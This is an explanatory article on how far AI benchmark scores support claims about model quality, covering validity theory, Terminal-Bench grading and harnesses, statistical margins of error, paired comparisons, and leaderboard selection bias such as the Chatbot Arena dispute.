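# What benchmark scores establish about the quality and correctness of AI systems

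## What a benchmark score is and which claims are drawn from it

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for grading a system's performance on them. A benchmark score is the resulting grade, usually a percentage. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test data and performance metrics that represents a task or ability and that a community of researchers has adopted for comparing models.

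Benchmark results have influenced the direction of AI research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces two turning points to them. In 1987, the best AI of the time did no better than simple statistical methods on a speech-to-text benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the result helped cause a long funding shortage. In 2012, a neural network far outperformed its rivals at classifying images on the ImageNet benchmark, and the deep learning boom began.

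A percentage score is hard to interpret because people can draw different claims from it. A developer may conclude that a model can program, while a buyer may conclude from the same score that the model will do the buyer's work. There can be good evidence for the first claim even when there is none for the second.

### From one prompt to a percentage

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark for AI agents, systems in which a language model repeatedly issues commands to a computer and reads the output. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, or items, from fields such as software engineering, security and data science. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts to each item: a written instruction, a container (an isolated computing environment that starts in the same state every time), a set of program tests, and a reference solution showing one valid way to do the task.

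*Terminal-Bench Task Design* includes a very simple example, "hello-world". Its instruction reads: "Create a file called /app/hello.txt. Write 'Hello, world!' to it." The software around the model, known as the harness, starts the container and passes the instruction to the agent. The agent issues a command that creates the file, may open the file to check it, and stops. Harbor, the harness that comes with Terminal-Bench 2.0, then copies the tests into the container and runs them. The test script must write the result to a small file. For most items, according to Harbor's documentation, the script writes a 1 if the tests succeed and a 0 if they don't, so an agent that completes only part of the task gets a 0.

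The program tests are the grader here, the part of a benchmark that decides whether an output passes. Other benchmarks use an answer key, a human or a second language model. A reasonable test for "hello-world" would check that the file is in the right place and contains the right words. An agent that also deleted everything else in the folder would still pass. Tests can also make the opposite error and fail correct work. The reference solution offers some protection against this because Harbor can run it in place of the agent, and if it fails, something is wrong with the item.

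The score is then the percentage of items passed. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), researchers ran OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 on 36 of the 89 items and kept the other 53 for a later test. The model passed 21 of the 36, a score of 58.33%. The two decimal places slightly overstate the precision of the score, since one more pass would have added 2.8 points.

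A benchmark score also depends on a rule for averaging, because a language model's output varies from one attempt to the next. Runs for the public leaderboard make five attempts at each item, and the final score is the mean pass rate across them, according to the implementation notes in *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. Suppose an agent passes an item on two of five attempts. The mean gives it 0.4 for that item, pass@5 gives it 1 because it requires only one success in five, and a rule that requires a majority of successes gives it 0. A programmer who can check the results and try again may care most about pass@5, while one who has to use the first attempt should look at the mean. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from institutes in nine countries and the European Union for outside evaluators, warns that the choice of averaging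 rule affects what the evaluation measures. For example, it recommends worst-case statistics when the purpose is to assess risk.

The harness also affects the score, so "the model's score" is shorthand for the score of a model in a particular harness. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent, and 78.2% inside Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference agent. Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable scores 83.1% inside Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, and 80.4% inside Terminus 2. GPT-5.5 is therefore slightly ahead when each model runs in its own company's agent, and slightly behind when both run in Terminus 2. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so neither ordering is secure.

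The items in a benchmark can also change between versions. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that the revision repaired 28 of 89 items. Some depended on outside software that had since changed, some allowed too little time or computing power for a valid solution to finish, and some had instructions that did not match their tests. According to Terminal-Bench, version 4.0 dropped 8 more items and fixed 19. These changes make it risky to compare scores across reports. GPT-5.5 in Terminus 2 has appeared twice in this account, with scores of 58.33% and 78.2%. The two runs used different versions of the benchmark and different selections of items, and perhaps different settings for how long the model reasons. It is impossible to tell from the percentages alone how much of the 20-point gap comes from each difference.

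### Validity belongs to the claim

Specialists in educational and psychological testing now largely judge validity by how a test's scores are interpreted. They once called a test valid if it measured what it was supposed to measure, which is also a natural way to think about whether a benchmark is valid. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores rather than to the test, because scores depend on who is responding and in what setting as well as on the items. Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), described a procedure for checking validity, which is to state the claim, write out the inferences and assumptions that lead from the score to the claim, and ask how plausible each of them is.

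A test score can support a claim about someone's ability without justifying a decision based on that claim. *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) describes a hypothetical college that uses an algebra test to place new students in either calculus or remedial algebra. If the test is reliable and covers the algebra that calculus requires, a low score supports the claim that a student is weak in algebra. It supports placing the student in the remedial course only if that course works. If students finish the course no better prepared than when they started, the placement is a mistake, even though the test still measures algebra just as well.

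In the same example, testers say that "John got a 60 on the placement test" without adding that he took it on May 6, in auditorium B, and that Professor Jones scored it. They assume that the day, the room and the scorer made no difference. "GPT-5.5 scores 83% on Terminal-Bench" similarly leaves out Codex CLI, version 2.1 and the five attempts. The Terminus 2 result is a reason to think that at least the omission of Codex CLI matters.

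A benchmark can be bad even if validity belongs only to the claims drawn from it. A benchmark whose grader accepts wrong outputs gives poor support to almost any claim, and "bad benchmark" is fair shorthand for that. Calling a benchmark "valid" because it supports one claim is misleading, since it may not support others.

Kane added that more ambitious claims need more support but tend to be more useful. Benchmark scores are hard to interpret mainly because the claims they support best are the ones that few people want to make.

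### The claims in order of ambition

GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex CLI. At least six claims about the system might follow from a score like this, each requiring its own further assumption.

1. It passed these items. This assumes that the grader accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones.
2. It would pass similar items. This assumes that the items fairly represent some wider population, and that the system had not already met them in training.
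3. It is better than another system. This assumes that both systems ran under comparable conditions and that the gap is too large to be luck.
4. It has a named ability, such as reasoning. This assumes that passing depends on that ability, and not on something else that also produces passes.
5. It will do well in use. This assumes that the test resembles real use in whatever respects matter to success.
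6. It is correct in general. This assumes some ground for believing that the system behaves rightly on every input it may receive, including all those that nobody tested.

The first two claims are easy to confuse, but they concern different quantities. Benchmark accuracy is the expected pass rate on the exact items in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is the expected pass rate on the wider population of items that the benchmark samples. Most readers of leaderboards want to know generalized accuracy, but a leaderboard estimates benchmark accuracy.

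Inferring a named ability from a score is a different kind of step, because nobody can observe an ability directly. Psychologists call such an ability a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of it. The same correct answers can fit more than one description of what a model can do. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the example of a model that does well on a set of legal questions. The model may be good at legal reasoning, at answering questions about a supplied text, or at spotting patterns in questions from familiar sources. These descriptions can imply the same result on every test item but different results on a request that requires looking up current law. Adding a thousand more questions of the same kind may not help distinguish between them.

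Claims about use don't have to depend on claims about ability. A law firm can try a tool on a sample of its own cases, with its own lawyers checking the output, and learn something about how the tool will serve the firm without deciding whether the model can reason. But the firm can't assume that a good benchmark result and a good local trial add up to a single, stronger argument. Reynolds points out that two inferences can each have good support while the chain made from them has none, because the conclusion of the first is not the premise of the second. A study of a bare model answering questions about supplied texts and a study of memos that lawyers have reviewed both concern "legal work", but they may have little else in common. Kane's framework can already account for this gap, as Reynolds acknowledges, but it is easy to miss when different people produced the two studies.

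Unlike the other five claims, general correctness allows no failures. It requires a specification that states what counts as right behaviour for every permitted input, and the system must meet that specification on all of them. If the grader is right, a score of 83.4% shows that the system failed on some permitted inputs, which is enough to refute general correctness for the kind of task in the benchmark. A score of 100% would not establish it, because the system could still fail on permitted inputs that the benchmark doesn't include.

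A seventh claim, that a change to a system improved some targeted behaviour, does not fit into this order. For example, a developer might rewrite an agent's instructions to stop it saving files in the wrong folder, and want to know whether the rewrite worked. This claim assumes that nothing else relevant differed between the runs before and after the change, and that the benchmark's items exercise the targeted behaviour. It requires neither a high score nor any view about the system's abilities, but a broad benchmark can be a poor way to test it. A change that turned one of 89 items from certain failure into certain success would raise the score by 1.1 points, about half of the ±2.2 shown beside GPT-5.5's result in Codex CLI on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard.

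### Who relies on scores

Developers use benchmarks the most. They run them throughout development to check whether a model is improving, and again in public to market it. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark. A developer who misreads a score may keep a change that did nothing or discard one that worked.

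Buyers see the scores later and usually know less about how the tests went. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice about draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. If they misread a score, they can end up paying for a tool that does not do the job. Some vendors of legal research software advertised their products as free of hallucinations, the invented statements that language models sometimes produce. Reynolds notes that a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The vendors had based their claim on the design of the tools rather than on a score, but they likewise inferred how the tools would perform in use, and a lawyer who believed them ran the same risk as a buyer who misreads a score.

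Regulators have started to depend on benchmarks as well. Eriksson and colleagues read the EU's AI Act as giving benchmarks a large part in showing that high-risk systems meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. In the United States, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale published in October 2026 to help government agencies judge the risk from AI models in chemistry. In these risk assessments, a low score can mislead as badly as a high one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its guidance that evaluators who don't work carefully on prompts and settings may miss abilities that a model has. An agency that relied on such a result could clear a dangerous model.

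## From the tested items to others like them

A system that passes 80% of the items in a benchmark might pass 75% or 85% of other items like them. Whether a gap of that size is surprising depends on the score's margin of error. The same score has one margin for benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the tested items, and a wider one for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on items like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) formally distinguishes the two accuracies and shows that their margins must be calculated differently.

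An evaluator who estimated benchmark accuracy a second time would use the same items, so the score would change only where the system answered an item differently. Estimating generalized accuracy again would require fresh items, which might be easier or harder. A margin of error describes how much scores would vary across such repeats. Statisticians usually calculate it from the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between a score and the value it estimates. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, and a sound method produces intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time.

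Keller and colleagues ran 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a mix of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam-style questions in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. In that case, there is good evidence that one model does better on the tested questions, but not that it would do better on others like them.

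The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the item results divided by the square root of the number of items. On GPQA-Diamond, this gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The method treats differences in difficulty between items as noise, which makes sense only if the test could have used different items.

### Two sources of noise

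*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the margin of error for generalized accuracy by assuming that the items are a random draw from a much larger population of possible items.

Suppose a system has a fixed chance of passing each item, perhaps 95% on an easy one and 30% on a hard one. Its result on a randomly drawn item then varies for two reasons. First, the item may be easy or hard. The variance of the pass chances across the population is B, for "between items". Second, the system may be lucky or unlucky on the item it gets. An item with pass chance p contributes a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50% and zero when the system always passes or always fails. The average of this variance across the population is W, for "within items".

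Luck averages out to zero on every item, so the two variances simply add. Running each item k times and averaging divides W by k. It leaves B alone, because every run faces the same item. Averaging over n independent items then divides the whole sum by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error for generalized accuracy = √((B + W/k) / n)

For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed, so B drops out:

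standard error for benchmark accuracy = √(W / (k × n))

As an invented example, take a benchmark of 500 items on which a system scores 80%, with B = 0.06 and W = 0.10.

| Runs per item | Standard error for generalized accuracy | Standard error for benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 1.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Unlimited | 1.1 points | 0 |

Ten runs cut the standard error for generalized accuracy by about a third, and even unlimited runs would barely reduce it further. If the same 5,000 answers each came from a different item, the standard error would fall to 0.6 points.

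You can't tell from the score alone how the noise divides between B and W. With pass-or-fail grading, they always add up to the pass rate times the failure rate, here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A system that always passes four-fifths of the items and never passes the rest has B = 0.16 and W = 0, so its benchmark score would be identical on every run. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, uses this extreme case to show how badly the usual method can overstate the noise in benchmark accuracy. A system that has an 80% chance of passing each item has B = 0 and W = 0.16, and repeating an item then reduces the noise exactly as much as adding a new one.

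Separating B from W requires running each item at least twice and recording the results for each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish these records, which they routinely discard after computing the overall score.

Keller and colleagues estimated the split with a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression in which the chance of a pass depends on the model's ability and the item's difficulty. It gave narrower margins for generalized accuracy than the simple formula but required more assumptions about the items. It also showed a difference between two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, although models averaged roughly 83% on both. On "Penguins in a Table", word problems about small tables of data, models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On "Formal Fallacies",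 which requires judging whether arguments are valid, results varied less between questions and more between runs of the same question. An evaluator who can run more tests should therefore lean towards new questions for "Penguins in a Table" and repeated runs for "Formal Fallacies".

### How much repetition helps

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both components for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, with five runs per problem for each of two prompts. With the more detailed prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 59.6%. The 95% interval for that score was 4.1 points wide for those 99 problems and 18.2 points wide for new problems of the same kind. Treating the 495 answers as if they came from 495 different problems would give a width of 8.6 points, which is too wide for the 99 problems and too narrow for new ones.

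Repeating the runs could do little to reduce the 18.2 points. The average model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so W was small compared with B. Even unlimited runs would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% for the model that gained most. Zhou and colleagues limit this finding to one benchmark and one temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is.

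Agents can vary a good deal more from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models, each in two harnesses and at two temperatures, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported issues in real software projects that an agent has to resolve. Each of the 12 configurations was run ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. This gap tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better guide to how far one run can be trusted. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

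Every run used the same 500 items, so the variation between runs reflects only noise in benchmark accuracy. The formulas give a rough estimate of the additional uncertainty about new items. The model DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which implies that W and B were both about 0.11. The standard error of a single run is then about 2.1 points for generalized accuracy, and unlimited runs would reduce it to about 1.5. Repeated runs would reduce the error more for this agent than they did for any of the models on LeetCode, but most of the uncertainty about new items would remain.

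Small early differences between runs can decide the outcome. For example, two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same item produced identical text for 93 tokens (word fragments). One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and inserted its code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory and resolved the issue.

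Both of those runs used temperature 0, where a model always picks the likeliest next token and should in theory repeat its output exactly, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause differences. Temperature 0 did not reduce the run-to-run spread for any combination of model and harness. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score in the other harness from 31.4% to 20.4%, so an evaluator who chose it to get more consistent scores would have measured a much worse agent.

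Miller had already advised against lowering the temperature for this purpose, partly because it can turn one kind of noise into another. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, it always passes the questions it had a better than 50% chance of getting right and always fails the others. W falls to zero, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs cannot reduce B.

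Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs it takes to detect an improvement. At the median standard deviation, detecting a true gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes 36. (These figures assume the conventional 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gain.) Even then, the runs would establish an improvement only on those 500 items.

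Many published margins of error also cover only the variation between reruns. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives as examples OpenAI's system cards (the reports that accompany its models), the benchmarks MLE-bench and PaperBench, and the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0. OpenAI warns that its method "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

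The margin for new items can be much larger than the margin for reruns. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with a margin of ±2.2 points. If that is a 95% margin that covers only reruns, as on the version 2.0 leaderboard, then W is about 0.06, B is about 0.08, and the margin for new items like the benchmark's 89 is about ±6 points.

### Small benchmarks and related items

These margins rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows how the usual method fails when there are few items. With one run per item, the standard error is approximately √(score × (1 − score) / n). An agent that passes 20 items out of 20 gets a standard error of zero, as if it could never fail. If it passes 19, its 95% interval runs from 85% to an impossible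 105%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which contains every true pass rate that would make the observed count reasonably unsurprising. The Wilson interval is 84% to 100% for the agent that passed all 20 items and 76% to 99% for the one that passed 19. In simulations with 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. That shortfall is modest, and it matters little for a benchmark of several hundred unrelated items.

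Related items are a bigger problem. In a reading test, a model that misunderstands one passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlation between results on items from the same source. If those results always agree, each source counts as a single item. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions in 588 groups, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

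Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a starker case in GSM-Symbolic, a maths benchmark in which each problem has many variants made from the same template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and compared a small maths model's scores on them. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants from each of 10 templates. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value about half the time.

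The size of the effect depends on how many items come from each source, m, and on how strongly results on items from the same source correlate, ρ. Sharing sources multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

For GSM-Symbolic, ρ was about 0.74. With ten variants per template the factor is 7.7, so 100 problems are worth about 13 unrelated ones.

The 500 items of SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects. For a typical system, the correlation between results on items from the same project (ρ) is only about 0.03, but even that matters when each project supplies an average of 42 items. It reduces the effective number of items by a factor of about 2.4, so for a claim about other software projects, the 500 items provide about as much information as 200 unrelated ones. The true figure is probably lower, since some projects supply far more items than others.

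Clustering can't give reliable intervals for a benchmark with very few sources. When Qiu drew 40 items from a single project, intervals based on resampling whole projects never contained the true value, because one project provides no information about how projects differ. Estimating ρ from earlier results worked much better, and on SWE-bench Verified the public results of three other systems were nearly as useful as those of ten.

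### If nobody drew the items at random

The margin for generalized accuracy is based on the assumption that the items are a random sample from some population, but they seldom are. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring what Matters* that only 17.1% of 445 benchmarks used any random sampling. Benchmark builders more often write items themselves, or reuse exam questions and older benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues say they chose their 99 problems because they were the most recent available. Those problems are close to a complete set from one period, and LeetCode's problems from other years may well be different.

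Unrepresentative items bias a benchmark's score, and adding more items chosen the same way does not reduce the bias. Suppose a system would pass 60% of the programming jobs that its users bring to it, but 80% of the jobs that are easy to grade automatically. If a benchmark includes only the easily graded jobs, the system's score will be something like 80% ± 3.5 points with 500 items and 80% ± 0.35 points with 50,000. Both scores overstate its pass rate on users' jobs by about 20 points.

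*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately produced this kind of error. The researchers estimated people's satisfaction with AI responses from a sample in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to appear as the others, but treated the sample as random. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

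None of this affects the margin of error for benchmark accuracy, which depends on chance in the system's answers, not in the choice of items. Ye argues that benchmark accuracy is the right quantity to estimate when the items matter in themselves, for example when an auditor checks a fixed collection of documents. Similarly, a company that tests a chatbot on every question in its help centre may care only about those questions.

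For generalized accuracy, the margin describes how much the score would vary if someone could repeat the process that produced the items and get a new set of the same kind. This is easy to do with GSM-Symbolic's variants, but mostly hypothetical for items that a few experts wrote by hand, since nobody knows exactly what another set would contain.

A margin of error that assumes random sampling is still useful for rejecting claims. If the margin is ±6 points even under that generous assumption, a claim about new tasks that depends on a 3-point difference has little support. The exception is when a benchmark's builders deliberately spread its items over the relevant topics, because the formula can then overstate the noise. Qiu found that taking five items from each of eight software projects gave slightly steadier scores than taking 40 at random.

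The margin of error is much weaker as positive evidence. A score of 80% ± 1 point gives buyers no reason to expect 80% on their own tasks, unless they have a separate reason to think those tasks resemble the benchmark's. Messing makes the same point about a benchmark for toxic language that leaves out coded hate speech. Its results may be precise, but they are incomplete.

Some evaluators can avoid the problem by drawing their own random sample. A firm with 20,000 support requests from last year could pick 500 of them at random and use those as its benchmark. The margin of error for generalized accuracy would then be valid, at least for last year's requests.

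## Whether one system is better than another

A buyer choosing between two systems only needs to know which would pass more of the buyer's tasks, and this is often easier to find out than either system's exact pass rate. If a benchmark happens to contain unusually hard items, both systems will score too low, but much of that error cancels out when their scores are compared.

### Testing both systems on the same items

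A paired comparison takes advantage of this by comparing two systems item by item on the same items. Let A be the first system's result on an item, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let B now stand for the second system's result. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

When two systems tend to pass and fail the same items, their item scores, A and B, have positive covariance, which lowers Var(A − B). The standard error of the gap between their mean scores is the square root of Var(A − B) / n, where n is the number of items, so a test can detect smaller gaps between such systems. An unpaired comparison leaves out the covariance, as if each system had taken a different test.

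Suppose one system passes 410 of 500 items and another passes 400, a lead of 2 percentage points. An unpaired comparison gives this lead a standard error of 2.5 points. If the first system passes 45 items that the second fails, and the second passes 35 that the first fails, the paired standard error is 1.8 points, and the lead could easily be luck. If those counts are 15 and 5, the paired standard error is 0.9 points, and the lead is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The scores are 82% and 80% in both cases, so the percentages alone can't show whether a lead this small is real.

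The margin of error beside each score cannot show whether one system is better than another, because the right margin for a comparison depends on how similar the two models are (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). Wang calculated paired standard errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models have similar scores and answer each item once, the standard error of the gap between them is usually about the same as that of a single score. For two systems near 80% on 500 items, that is 1.8 points, so a lead has to be about 3.5 points to be statistically significant.

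Averaging over repeated runs can considerably reduce the score gap needed for significance. In one of Wang's examples, the models solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. An unpaired comparison with one answer per problem requires a gap of 11 points. Either pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Pairing and averaging work so much better together because each removes a different source of noise. Pairing cancels most of the noise from the choice of items, since similar models tend to fail the same ones, and averaging over repeated runs removes random variation in the answers. Because pairing has already removed most of the noise from differences between problems, repeated runs can improve a comparison more than they improved the single scores on LeetCode.

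Wang also analysed two training runs of a coding model on SWE-bench Verified. Both started from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and one run stayed ahead of the other throughout. Every measurement used the same 500 items, so this steady lead can't show which run would be ahead on other items. An unpaired analysis could not distinguish the two runs. A paired analysis with one attempt per item put the lead at 1.7 standard errors, a little short of the 1.96 required at the 5% level. Averaging each item's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5, which would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons of equally good systems. The averaged result applies to a stretch of training, not to any one checkpoint.

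Wang's method also does not account for many of these items coming from the same software projects, so 3.5 standard errors probably overstates the evidence that the better run would win on other projects.

### A model or a model with its harness

Pairing cancels only factors that affect both systems equally. If one system had more memory or a better harness, the score gap includes that advantage. Repeating the runs measures the gap more precisely but doesn't remove the advantage.

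Changing the harness can affect a model's score more than the differences between models on a leaderboard. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, reports that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking.

Computing resources also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource setups. The model scored 6 points higher with no resource limit than under the strictest setup, which shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the resources that the benchmark specifies for the task.

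Fewer crashes explain only part of the increase. Raising the resource limit to three times the specified amount cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely changed, because most of the agents that crashed were unlikely to reach a correct solution anyway. Removing the limit cut failures by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4 points. Beyond three times the specified amount, the extra resources were helping the agent solve problems it would otherwise have failed.

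A resource limit can favour one model over another even when it is the same for both. One Terminal-Bench task, "bn-fit-modify", involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large collection of standard data science software, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which takes far less memory, so they have an advantage under a tight limit that disappears under a generous one.

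The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added about 1.5 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

Many companies host open models on their own servers, and a model's score also depends on which host is used. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, and every model's score varied by host. Some hosts cut answers short, and others returned errors, which Epoch AI counted as failures in this experiment. The developer MiniMax has reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and a standard one on tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service.

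A change of harness can also reverse a ranking, as it did for GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Fable on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard. That reversal may be due to chance. The gap between the two models changed by 2.5 points, but variation between runs alone would leave a margin of about ±4 points on that change, even if pairing the results cancelled all the noise from the choice of items.

Which comparison to use depends on the claim. Someone deciding whether to buy Codex CLI or Claude Code should compare the two products, harness included. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method produced a better model should hold the harness fixed, as Epoch AI suggests for comparing models. But a fixed harness may suit the way one model works, just as a memory limit can. The claim that one model is better than another is therefore more convincing if the model leads in several harnesses. A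 lead in only one is safer to describe as a lead for that combination of model and harness.

### How choosing the best result inflates it

Suppose a developer trains ten equally good variants of a model, each with a true pass rate of 80%, and measures each with a standard error of 1.8 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the top score will average about 82.8%, which is 2.8 points above the true rate. Each score is unbiased on its own, but picking the highest and reporting it as if it were the only one introduces a bias. That bias would be about 1 point with two variants and 4 points with 50.

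These figures assume that the errors are independent. If the developer tests every variant on the same items, and the same items are hard for all of them, an easy set of items raises all ten scores together, so only luck in the answers can favor one variant over the others. In the earlier example of a system that scores 80% on 500 items, that luck alone gave a standard error of 1.4 points, which would make the best of ten look 2.2 points better than it is.

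This kind of selection became controversial in 2025 because of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on public votes. Users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into ratings. On the usual rating scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could privately test several unreleased variants and publish only the best result. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They also submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling the operators. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069,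 with four other models between them.

The operators, now called Arena, replied that the margins of error for the two copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes the best of several scores benefits from ordinary noise.

Arena has a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the benefit of private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The simulated variants also differed in true quality, so some of the gain came from finding a better model, which is not an error. According to Arena's analysis, testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and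 the bias shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning less than 52% of the votes.

That advantage is small, but it can change the order of models that are nearly tied. The May 2025 policy of LMArena, as the company was then called, allows any developer to test several variants before release. If a developer tests more than ten at once, the published score is labelled provisional until the model has received 2,000 new votes.

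A fixed benchmark receives no new votes, so the inflation remains until somebody retests the winner. The inflation can occur without private testing, because the top score on a leaderboard is already the highest of many. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect for SWE-bench Verified, where two of 173 systems tied for first place at 79.2%. They repeatedly drew 268 items at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and measured how far the winner's score on each sample exceeded its score on all 500. After scaling the average excess to the size of the full benchmark, they estimated that the top score was 0.9 points too high.

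In 2025 the record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Many of these records are therefore weak evidence that the new system was better than the previous one, though they weren't necessarily false, since luck had probably inflated the previous record too. When Xu and colleagues calculated how often each system's rank would change with different test items, they put 13 systems in a leading group whose order the benchmark could not determine.

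Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation in the winner's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Xu and colleagues checked their correction by choosing the winner on half of the items and scoring it again on the other half. The winner's average error was 2.4 points without the correction and 0.7 points with it. A developer can use the same split without special statistics, by choosing the best variant on one set of items and reporting its score on another. Adding items also reduces the inflation, but halving it takes about four times as many.

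### Whether rankings carry over to new tests

A system that really is better than another on one benchmark may not be better on a different one. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and author of a book on benchmarks, argues that rankings still carry over to new data much better than scores do.

In a classic 2019 study of image recognition, researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, which the researchers attributed to slightly harder images rather than to years of tuning models to the old test. The models that had done better on the old images still did better on the new ones, and by a larger margin. The old scores therefore showed correctly which models were better, even though they greatly overstated accuracy on new images. Much as in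 a paired comparison, the ranking held because the harder images lowered every model's score.

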